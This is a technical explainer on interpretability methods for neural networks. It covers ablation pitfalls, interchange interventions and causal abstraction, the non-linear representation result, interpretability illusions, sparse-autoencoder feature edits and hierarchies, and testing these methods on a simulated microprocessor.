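Suppose part P adds p = 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later part R adds 2 − 0.5p, so R lowers the score when p is large. The total is 10 − 3 = 7. If we remove P, R's contribution rises from −3 to 2 and the total becomes 2, a drop of only 5. If we hold R at −3 while removing P, the score drops by the full 10. The drop of 5 measures how much the output depends on P when R can change, and the drop of 10 measures P's direct contribution.

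Some compensation occurs without any backup, because many transformers rescale activations to a standard size before passing them to a layer. For example, rescaling the activations (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first signal leaves (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The second signal is now 25% stronger, even though no other part of the network has responded to the removal.

Besides hiding a part's role, backups can create a misleading double dissociation. Suppose task A needs P and at least one of Q and S, while task B needs Q and at least one of P and T. Removing P stops A, but B continues through Q and T. Removing Q stops B, but A continues through P and S. The result is a double dissociation, even though both tasks use P and Q. An experimenter would have to remove both P and T to discover P's role in B. A Shapley analysis would detect that role because it includes cases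 where T is already removed.

### What to put in place of the missing activity

An ablation replaces a unit's activity with another value, usually zero or the unit's average. Suppose a unit's activity is h = 10 + a, where a is −1 or 1 and carries the signal for task A. Task B doesn't use a but works only if h is above 5.

| Replacement for h | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | fails | fails |
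| Average (10) | fails | works |

Replacing h with zero removes both the signal and the constant level that B relies on, so the unit seems to serve both tasks. Replacing h with its average removes only the signal. Zero is better for testing whether B needs the unit at all, and the average is better for testing whether B uses the information the unit carries. However, the average may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives. For example, if a unit's activity is always −1 or 1, its average may be 0.

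Saha and colleagues sorted the units by how much their activity varied, then set them to zero, which could have affected the unit-level score of 0.00 for the tanh networks. A unit that varies during Anti but stays at 0.9 throughout DM1 would count as specialised for Anti, yet setting it to zero could still disrupt DM1. Repeating the ablation with each unit fixed at its average activity during the task would show how much of the disruption to other tasks came from using zero.

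In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) objects that setting activations to zero creates combinations of activations that no input could produce. Bleher instead proposes changing the input gradually so that the chosen units become less active, while the network computes all its activations as usual. This keeps the activations realistic, but the changed input also affects other units through routes that bypass the chosen ones.

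In one small hand-built network, the method found links in both directions between first-layer units and a later unit, although a later unit in a feedforward network can't affect an earlier one. The links therefore show that the units depend on related features of the input, not that one influences the other. Untrained networks produced structures about as large as those in trained ones, so Bleher concludes that the size of a structure is not evidence that the network learned it.

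## Swapping internal states to test a proposed algorithm

Ablation can show which tasks depend on part of a network, but not what that part computes. To find out, researchers can replace the part's activity with its activity on a different input, then check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

### Interchange interventions

The usual small example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does:

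answer = ((a = b) = (c = d)).

One algorithm for this task compares a with b, compares c with d, and then compares the two results. But a network might compute the answer directly from all four objects without working out whether a = b. Both methods always give the same answers, so we can't tell from the network's answers which one it uses.

An interchange intervention can test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. It uses a base input, such as (1, 1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (1, 2, 4, 4). The researcher runs the network on the source and saves the internal state thought to hold the result of "a = b". The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the corresponding state with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers.

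The same swap in the algorithm predicts the network's output. In the base input, a = b is True and c = d is False. Replacing the True with the source's False makes the two results match, so the answer should become True. Both inputs have the answer False on their own, so a network that outputs True after the swap can't have copied its answer from either run.

A single swap isn't enough, because a state that held "c = d" would also produce True here. A second source, (1, 2, 5, 6), separates the possibilities:

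| What the swapped state holds | Answer with source (1, 2, 4, 4) | Answer with source (1, 2, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | False | False |
| Whether a = b | True | True |
| Whether c = d | True | False |
| The final answer | False | True |

These swaps still can't distinguish a stored comparison from stored copies of a and b. Moving the source's a and b into the base gives (1, 2, 2, 3), for which the correct answer is also True. A good result at an early layer may therefore mean only that the network hasn't yet mixed the two pairs. Another check is to try swapping a alone, which should be impossible if only the comparison remains.

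Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps on held-out input pairs after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If half the correct answers are True, guessing scores 50%.

The general idea behind these tests is causal abstraction, in which a simple algorithm correctly predicts the effects of matched interventions on a more detailed system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

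τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate its state with τ, or we can use ω to find the matching intervention and run the algorithm with it. If the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, both methods give the same values for the algorithm's variables.

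### Learning which subspace to swap

The simplest kind of abstraction gives each variable in the algorithm its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network that works this way. One hidden unit computes max(0, a − b) and another computes max(0, b − a). Both are 0 if a = b, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so swapping these two units swaps the result of the comparison.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. Let p be 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise, let q do the same for c = d, and suppose a layer has the units h1 = p + q and h2 = p − q. For the first pair of inputs above, the base gives (1, 1) and the source gives (1, −1). Swapping h1 changes nothing, because it is 1 in both. Swapping h2 gives the source's whole state, so the answer is still False. Swapping only the part along the direction (1, 1), which carries p, gives (0, 0), the layer's state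 when neither pair matches, so the network answers True.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger developed with other colleagues, learns such directions. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the method works like this:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates each variable will get after the layer's activations h are rotated to z = Wh. In a layer of 16 units, "a = b" might get the first eight.
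2. Draw base and source inputs at random, and run the algorithm with the swap to get the target answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations. Copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent so that the target answer becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

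A swap can also replace several variables at once, taking each value from a different source. An earlier search over sets of units found no match for the algorithm in a network trained on hierarchical equality, but a rotation was enough to reveal it.

Causal scrubbing (Chan and colleagues, 2022) also replaces activations with ones from other inputs, but it is mainly used to test whether behaviour is preserved. If a state holds only whether a = b, then swapping the state from (1, 1, 2, 3) with the state from (5, 5, 7, 8) should not reduce performance. A state that the network ignores would also pass this check, so the method also resamples everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left something out. The researcher has to specify in advance which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the hypothesis. DAS learns this correspondence,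 so it is useful when nobody knows where a variable is stored. But it learns by searching for swaps that produce the predicted answers, so a high score may partly reflect the power of the search.

### Any network can match any algorithm

A rotation is one example of an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations before the swap and is undone afterwards. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if it can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

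- The possible inputs can be listed one by one (they are countable), as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that produces it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
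- The network answers every input correctly.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. Networks that set negative values to 0 can merge inputs, but Sutter and colleagues didn't see this happen in the ones they studied. The third assumption can fail in language models, whose last layer is sometimes too narrow to make every token the top choice, though this seems to be rare in practice.

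The proof works because there are more real numbers than inputs. A simplified version for hierarchical equality needs a layer with only two coordinates. We number the inputs and choose a map that rewrites the activations for input n as the code (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so a lookup table can recover the value of "a = b" from the first coordinate. If the base is input 7 and the source is input 12, swapping the first coordinate gives (12, 7). No input has this code, so we can choose which activations it maps back to. The algorithm's output after this swap is True, so we choose an activation vector that makes the network output True and isn't already assigned to another code.

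We can do this for every possible swap without running out of vectors, because there are only countably many swaps and a vector that clearly favours True has uncountably many neighbours that also favour True. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry forward the values of earlier variables.

This construction doesn't require the network to have compared a with b. The network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce both answers, while the map lists the output the algorithm would give after each swap. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

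### What the experiments found

To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. One used sets of individual units, one used rotations, and one used a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated non-linear functions and still be inverted. The network under study had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. (Its inputs were vectors of real numbers, which strictly speaking aren't countable.)

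Sets of units generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. But this drop disappeared with the non-linear map, which gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

An algorithm that stores *a* and computes the answer from it in one step stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments indicated that *a* could still be identified from the activations, so the network had probably not discarded *a* after comparing it with *b*. They also indicated that the reversible network was too small to learn the map. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

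The other experiments used the Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The two larger models (160 million and 410 million parameters) learned the task, but the two smaller ones (31 million and 70 million) did not. With a non-linear map, IIA was perfect for models of all four sizes before training, but after training it was lower in the two smaller models.

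The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA later in training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. The maps had worked on new sentences containing names from the training set, so the usual held-out test had not shown how much they depended on those names.

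### Does restricting the map solve the problem?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that almost anything implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new theorem shows that causal relations aren't enough either if the mapping is unrestricted.

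One example is a circuit that computes D1 = (a = b) but never uses it. Another part, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2, so swapping D1 doesn't change the output. But we can define a new variable E = (D1 = D2), which always equals (c = d), and describe the circuit by D1 and E instead of D1 and D2. To swap (a = b) in this description, we replace D1, keep E, and recompute D2 as (D1 = E). The output then matches the prediction of the three-comparison algorithm.

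However, the final comparison happens in the translation from E back to D2, not in the circuit. No linear map could produce this result, because the same change in D1 must raise D2 on some inputs and lower it on others.

Geiger and colleagues still say that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives an experimenter perfect control over it. They argue that the restriction should instead apply to what counts as an explanation. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect that it will. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. We couldn't make that prediction from an algorithm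 that exists only through a lookup table.

The low scores on unfamiliar names are good evidence for this view because they show that a map can score almost perfectly and still fail to generalise. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price falls within a range, a variant might give the price in another currency.

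Geiger and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. In the main experiments, this was true only for the algorithm that stores *a*. The other algorithms reached high IIA, some of them on untrained networks.

The reply also leaves open which maps to allow. Linear maps rule out the unused comparison in the circuit, and their scores followed the language model's ability much more closely than the eight-layer map's did. But a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Linear maps can also miss real structure. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences stored symbols in a non-linear "onion" code, with direction indicating the symbol and magnitude its position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear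 causal variable in a pretrained large language model, and they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity as in probing, where a powerful probe may learn a property that the network doesn't use. They suggest using a linear map when there is reason to think the features are linear, but see no principled way to choose a map otherwise. Running the same search on an untrained network at least shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

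### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Even a linear swap can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of the one that normally carries the feature. They called this an interpretability illusion.

A network with three units can show how this happens. A feature s is −1 or 1. Unit w equals s, and so does unit u, but nothing reads u. Unit v is 0 on every input, although later layers would respond if it changed. The network's answer is the sign of w + 2v. Suppose a researcher studies only u and v, with s = −1 in the base and s = 1 in the source:

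| What the researcher swaps | u | v | w + 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit u | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit v | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both units | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last swap changes the answer, and it does so exactly as it would in an algorithm that uses s. The two inputs differ by (1, 1) along this direction, so the swap moves the state by that amount. Because the inputs differ in u, swapping along this direction also changes v, which affects the answer. Yet on ordinary inputs the answer depends entirely on w. DAS could easily find the direction (1, 1), because it searches for directions that make the swap succeed.

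In this example, swapping both units exposes the problem. If a subspace carries the feature to the output, swapping a larger part that contains it should normally work too, unless the larger part also carries something that cancels the effect. The researcher can also check whether the edited state resembles any natural one. Each value in an interchange intervention comes from a real input, but the combination may not. In the rotation example, the state (0, 0) occurs whenever neither pair matches, but no input produces v = 1.

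Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Jørgensen and colleagues also made the second point. That point is fair, because v can affect the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. But the swap isn't evidence that the network uses the direction (1, 1) to process s, which is usually what researchers want to know.

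### Finding an algorithm without proposing one

All of these tests start with a proposed algorithm, and there may be no good candidate for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Success with one candidate also doesn't rule out others, since Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar try to learn the high-level model from recordings of the low-level system.

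They assume that the units influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. This makes the table of influences "low-rank", which means that a few patterns of connection are enough to build the whole table. Suppose units 1 and 2 feed factor F, which affects units 4 and 5, while units 2 and 3 feed factor G, which affects units 5 and 6. The influences between units are then:

| | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
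|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Unit 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Unit 3 | no | yes | yes |

The row for unit 2 combines the other two rows, so two factors account for the whole table. To make the factors identifiable, Saulus and colleagues add an "anchor" assumption that each factor has at least one unit that feeds only that factor and at least one unit that only that factor affects. Units 1 and 4 are anchors for F, and units 3 and 6 are anchors for G. The rows of units 1 and 3 show which units F and G affect, respectively, and the columns of units 4 and 6 show which units feed them.

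They prove that a model containing only the factors is a causal abstraction of the model containing only the units, and that with anchors the connections are unique except for the factors' labels. The factors' values are less constrained than the connections, since in general any invertible function could relabel them. But if each factor is a weighted sum of the units that feed into it, only its scale and zero point are undetermined. Recovering the influences from data also requires that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones.

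In 13 simulated settings that met the assumptions, the learned factors should have matched the true ones except for scale and zero point. The correlation between the learned and true factors averaged 0.83 across these settings. Randomly rotating the true factors in some of these settings still gave average correlations of 0.64 to 0.70, so the learned factors were clearly better than arbitrary mixtures but far from exact.

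Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, then fitted three factors to each network's 96 hidden activations. They expected to find divisibility by 2 and by 3. The factors matched these concepts with an average score of 0.72 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, compared with 0.07 for controls such as divisibility by 5 or 7.

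The controls are too easy to beat, because divisibility by 5 or 7 is unrelated to the answer. Among whole numbers, divisibility by 6 correlates at about 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and at about 0.63 with divisibility by 3, so a factor that tracked only the final answer would also beat the controls. One factor correlated at 0.80 with divisibility by 2, which is better evidence because the answer alone would explain only a weaker correlation. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was weaker, with a score of 0.32. The recorded activations left out the input digits, which can affect many first-layer units at once, so the assumption about unrecorded variables seems doubtful.

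The method requires the researcher to know the number of factors in advance, and Saulus and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes a network's answers as the learned model predicts. An interchange intervention could test the divisibility factor. Neither 8 nor 9 is divisible by 6, but 9 is divisible by 3. If the factor encodes divisibility by 2, replacing its value in the run on 9 with its value from the run on 8 should make the network answer that 9 is divisible by 6.

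## Editing learned features to test what they and their hierarchy do

An interchange intervention requires a proposed algorithm that predicts the result of each swap. Most features found in language models have only a label, such as "plural" or "marriage", and no such algorithm. Researchers can still remove or strengthen these features and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Three kinds of edit

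One edit removes a property that a probe can decode. If the probe reads the direction w, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation vector h that lies along w, then runs the rest of the model:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

If this changes the behaviour more than removing a random direction does, the model probably uses something that lies along w.

Subtracting a single direction may not remove the property. Suppose p is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and two units have activations h1 = p and h2 = p + n, where n tracks something else, such as how common the word is. The best linear probe gives all its weight to h1. Removing that direction sets h1 to 0, but a new probe can still decode p from h2. If the researcher also removes the second direction, n disappears along with p, and any change in behaviour might be due to losing n. Training a new probe for p after each edit shows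 whether p can still be decoded, but not whether the edit also removed other information.

Guo and colleagues studied the other two edits, ablation and steering. Ablation subtracts an SAE latent's contribution zd from the activations, where z is the latent's activation and d is its direction. Steering adds cd to the activations, where c is a strength that the researcher chooses. Ablation removes only what the SAE assigns to that latent, so other latents may still carry the same concept.

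SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. If a researcher replaces the activations with an edited reconstruction and compares the result with the model's ordinary output, the difference includes the effect of reconstruction error. To avoid this, the researcher can subtract zd from the original activations, or compare two reconstructions that differ only in the ablated latent.

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) gives working definitions for judging feature edits. A set of features is sufficient if activating it improves the model's reasoning in one language, necessary if suppressing it impairs reasoning in another, and specific if editing random or excluded features doesn't have the same effect. The first two definitions are weaker than the logical senses of the words because they cover only the edits and inputs tested.

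Testing whether an ablation's effect is specific to the chosen features can change the conclusion. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the activations of a recurrent network that solves problems such as mazes. Ablating the latents with the largest activations affected performance, but ablating the same number of random latents had a comparable effect. Performance clearly depended on the activations, but the size of a latent's activation didn't show which latents mattered most.

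The results of steering also depend on its strength. The protocol in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares a single latent, a set of latents and a matched random direction over a range of strengths. It includes sets because other latents can compensate when only one is steered. As the strength increases, the effect may grow steadily, switch to a different behaviour while the text stays coherent, or break down. A test at one strength can't distinguish these patterns.

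### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. These texts show what activates the latent, but not how it affects the rest of the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predict both from the weights, without running the model on any text.

A latent's encoder weights determine which activations switch it on, so comparing those weights with the model's input vectors for tokens suggests which tokens the latent detects. Comparing its decoder weights, which give the latent's direction, with the model's output vectors for tokens suggests which tokens it makes more likely. For example, a latent might detect "Paris" and promote "France", and a label based only on the texts that activate it most strongly would omit its effect on "France".

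Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and a few tokens dominate the scores. When they used the decoder weights, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. The proportion ranged from about 50% with loose cut-offs to 10% with strict ones, but the pattern across layers hardly changed.

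In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, few latents in the early layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Judging by the encoder weights, many latents detected coherent sets of tokens in the early layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Llama probably differs from Gemma because it uses separate vectors for input and output tokens, while Gemma uses the same ones for both.

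Latents can also affect attention, the process by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. Each attention head computes a query and a key at every position, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Liu and Deng calculate the query qᵢ that latent i would contribute and the key kⱼ that latent j would contribute to a head in the next layer. The link between them is

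sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √m,

where m is the number of dimensions in the head. In a real text, the pair contributes about zᵢzⱼsᵢⱼ to the attention score, so the link matters only when both latents are active. The calculation ignores the SAE's reconstruction error and only approximates the model's rescaling of activations.

To test the predictions about tokens, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 semantic latents in each of 16 layers, eight from Gemma-2-9B and eight from Llama. They ablated each one on the text that activated it most and compared the effect with that of ablating a non-semantic latent active at the same position. Depending on the layer, ablating the semantic latents changed the score of the predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic latents. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. In at least 88% of pairs, latents chosen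 for their predicted role in attention also affected the relevant head more than their comparison latents did.

Some of the gap between the semantic latents and their partners may come from larger edits. Liu and Deng matched the latents on the length of their decoder directions, but the size of an ablation is that length multiplied by the activation. Each semantic latent was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active. Liu and Deng also report how much the predicted token's score changed, but not whether it fell, as would be expected from the weights.

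Ablation tests only what a latent does to later layers. To test a prediction about what switches a latent on, a researcher would have to change the SAE's input and measure the latent's activation.

### Does a latent have the same effect every time?

Ablating a latent always subtracts the same direction, but later layers may respond differently depending on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effects vary. For each latent, they collected up to 64 prompts on which it was active and recorded how ablating it changed the score of every token in the vocabulary. One of their measures is the average cosine between the changes on different prompts.

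Suppose the vocabulary contains only "apple", "car" and "France", and these are also the correct answers to three copying prompts. One latent always promotes "France", while another promotes whichever word the model has to copy:

| | Ablation on prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" latent | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Copying latent | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 |

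Both latents have a consistent role, but only the first has a consistent effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues call the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like, after the pointers in computer programs that store the location of a value.

They studied three types of SAE (standard, top-k and Matryoshka), each with about 65,000 latents, at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. To find pointer-like latents, they used four tasks: copying words, assigning arbitrary labels, applying rules about fictional categories, and translating. They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts and in nearly all of its contexts. To find value-like latents, they searched automatically for ones that control the model's answer about which country a city is in.

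Ablating all the pointer-like latents found for a task lowered accuracy in each of the 12 combinations of task and SAE. On the labelling task, ablating nine latents of the top-k SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine control latents left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was smallest for copying with the standard SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the control. Because the controls matched the selected latents in how often and how strongly they were active, edit size is a less likely explanation for the drops here than in Liu and Deng's tests.

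But few latents had the same effect from prompt to prompt. Adding up the results for the three SAEs gives:

| Effect of ablating one latent | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Two opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern assigned | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

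The pointer-like total counts a latent once for each task it was selected for. The value-like total leaves out 8,750 latents with too few measurable effects.

The pointer-like result is partly due to how the latents were selected. A latent that is active whatever the correct answer is can hardly promote the same answer every time. The value-like result is more surprising, since those latents were selected for their influence on a particular kind of fact. But the search was for a set of latents that work together, so each may have little influence alone.

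The measure can also miss a consistent effect on one token, because it covers all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose ablating a latent always lowers the score of "France" by 1 and changes every other score by 0.01, up or down at random. The random changes have a squared length of about 256,000 × 0.01² = 25.6, so the cosine between the score changes on two prompts is about 1/(1 + 25.6) = 0.04. The latent would look inconsistent even though its effect on "France" never varied. So the study is good evidence that latents rarely shift the whole output in one fixed direction, but weaker evidence about whether steering can reliably control a particular answer.

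### What a causal parent–child link predicts

A hierarchy also makes predictions about how the effects of editing different latents are related. In the earlier example of feature absorption, a network represented a dog as p + c, where p is the direction for "animal" and c distinguishes dogs. Suppose it also represents a bird as p + b, where b is perpendicular to both and has the same length. Later layers use p to answer that the animal needs food, and c to answer that it barks. This predicts that:

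1. Removing p affects answers about food for dogs, birds and all other animals.
2. Removing c affects answers about barking but not answers about food.
3. Replacing c with b makes the network treat the dog as a bird, which still needs food.

The last prediction can't distinguish a hierarchy from a list of separate facts. A network without a hierarchy might represent dogs, birds and fish in three unrelated directions and learn separately that each needs food. Swapping a dog for a bird would still leave its answer about food unchanged.

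We can tell the two networks apart by testing the parent on a child that wasn't used to find it. Suppose we estimate "animal" as the average of the dog and bird vectors, then remove that direction from the fish vector. In the network without a hierarchy, the fish vector is perpendicular to this direction, so it doesn't change. In the hierarchical network, the fish vector's component along p falls by two-thirds, and would fall further if we averaged over more animals.

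The result also depends on the SAE. A dictionary with separate latents has one along p and one along c, but with absorption the "dog" latent points along p + c and the "animal" latent is off for dogs. The same network then gives different results when we ablate a latent on a text about a dog:

| Ablated latent | Answer about food | Answer about barking |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal", separate latents | lost | kept |
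| "Dog", separate latents | kept | lost |
| "Animal", with absorption | kept | kept |
| "Dog", with absorption | lost | lost |

When absorption occurs, the results of both ablations contradict the predictions, even though the network is hierarchical. Removing the direction p from the activations, instead of ablating the latent, would give the predicted result with either dictionary.

Some SAEs can introduce the opposite error, a link between parent and child that comes from the SAE's design. Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE and Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE gate each child by its parent, so setting the parent to 0 and recomputing the other latents also switches off the children. To find out what the network does, the researcher should subtract only the parent's contribution and leave the children unchanged.

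Ablation can also make a child latent seem more specific than it is. Ablating a "dog" latent won't affect texts about birds, because the latent is normally inactive there. A harder test would ablate it on texts about dogs and check whether answers about food stay the same.

### Which links researchers have tested

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, came closest to testing such a link. They used families of concepts from WordNet, such as fruit with its children apple, banana and pear. At layer 6 of Pythia-160m, they added or removed family directions and measured the change in the parent category's score relative to alternatives. The median changes were:

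| Edit | Change in the parent's relative score |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the reversed parent direction | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Ablate the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The child direction promoted the parent category as much as the parent direction did, which fits the idea that a child feature also has its parent's effects. But the measure covers only the parent category, so it can't show whether adding "apple" favours apples over pears. The identical medians could also mean that the parent and child directions were nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the family as a whole and suggest separating the parent direction from the part of the child direction perpendicular to it.

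The effects were small, since a change of 0.05 in the difference between two tokens' scores alters their relative odds by only about 5%. Ablating the parent had even less effect. The experiment is good evidence that these directions can influence the parent category, but not that they are necessary on ordinary prompts.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* proposes a different test, which edits a child's representation at every layer to replace its parent with another one, then checks whether the model predicts the new parent. For "Babe Ruth", the edit could replace "baseball player" with another occupation. This tests whether the edited part affects the category the model predicts, but not whether the edit preserves the child's other properties.

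In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduce AG-SAE, an SAE that learns a graph of latents that can have several parents. They selected the best latent for each of 26 concepts, such as "starts with the letter S", and tested it on held-out prompts. Ablating AG-SAE's latents had an average effect of 3.91 on the model's scores, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. Adding them had an effect of 4.79, compared with 4.22. Unrelated latents and random directions had average effects of at most 0.14. These experiments tested individual latents, so they don't show that any link in the graph is causal.

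Shen and colleagues evaluated the links without editing anything. They checked whether a link predicted activations on new text, whether the child improved the reconstruction beyond what its parents provided, and whether a language model judged the relationship sensible. About 70% of the links sampled from AG-SAE passed all three checks, compared with 51% for HSAE, a separate design by Luo and colleagues, and 19% for Tree SAE. The first two checks favour AG-SAE because they resemble the criteria it uses to choose links.

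Cao and colleagues also judged Tree SAE's links by the features' activations and directions. Muchane and colleagues set out to test H-SAE's reconstruction, its interpretability and whether its hierarchy made sense. None of these evaluations tests whether editing a parent feature affects all its children, or whether editing one child leaves the parent's effects unchanged.

One latent in AG-SAE, which responds to mentions of appellants in lawsuits, is a good case for such a test. One of its three parents responds to language about appeals, another to forms of words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and the third to the parties in a case. The child was active at 442 of the 448 positions where all three parents were active, but at no more than 38% of the positions where any one parent was active. The SAE calculates all four activations from the same vector, so this pattern doesn't mean that the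 parents switch the child on. Removing each parent's contribution separately could show whether the three affect different parts of what the model predicts about appellants.

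## Trials on systems whose mechanism is already known

Nobody knows which concepts the latent for appellants depends on, so Shen and colleagues could judge its links only indirectly, using measures such as reconstruction and a language model's assessment. Most methods for extracting structure have this problem. If two methods disagree about a brain or a trained network, either could be wrong, and even if they agree, they may share an error. To find out how often a method is right, researchers need to test it on a system whose mechanism they already know.

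### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Another team had mapped the connections between the chip's 3,510 transistors from photographs, accurately enough for the simulation to run old video games. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Those parts then move numbers between small stores called registers, or add them in an arithmetic unit.

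Jonas and Kording treated starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They lesioned each transistor by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the first picture of each game still appeared. They found 1,560 transistors whose lesion stopped all three games, 200 whose lesion stopped two and 186 whose lesion stopped only one. Lesioning any of the others had no effect.

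Each transistor on the chip belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, and none is specialised for a game, even if lesioning it stops only Donkey Kong. The games presumably differ in which circuits they need while starting up. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would together give a double dissociation. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks depend on different parts without showing what either part does. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

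Their other methods gave these results:

| Method | Result | What the chip is really like |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | One physical type, used in different circuits |
| Comparing switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The tuned transistors they examined don't directly control brightness |
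| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions |
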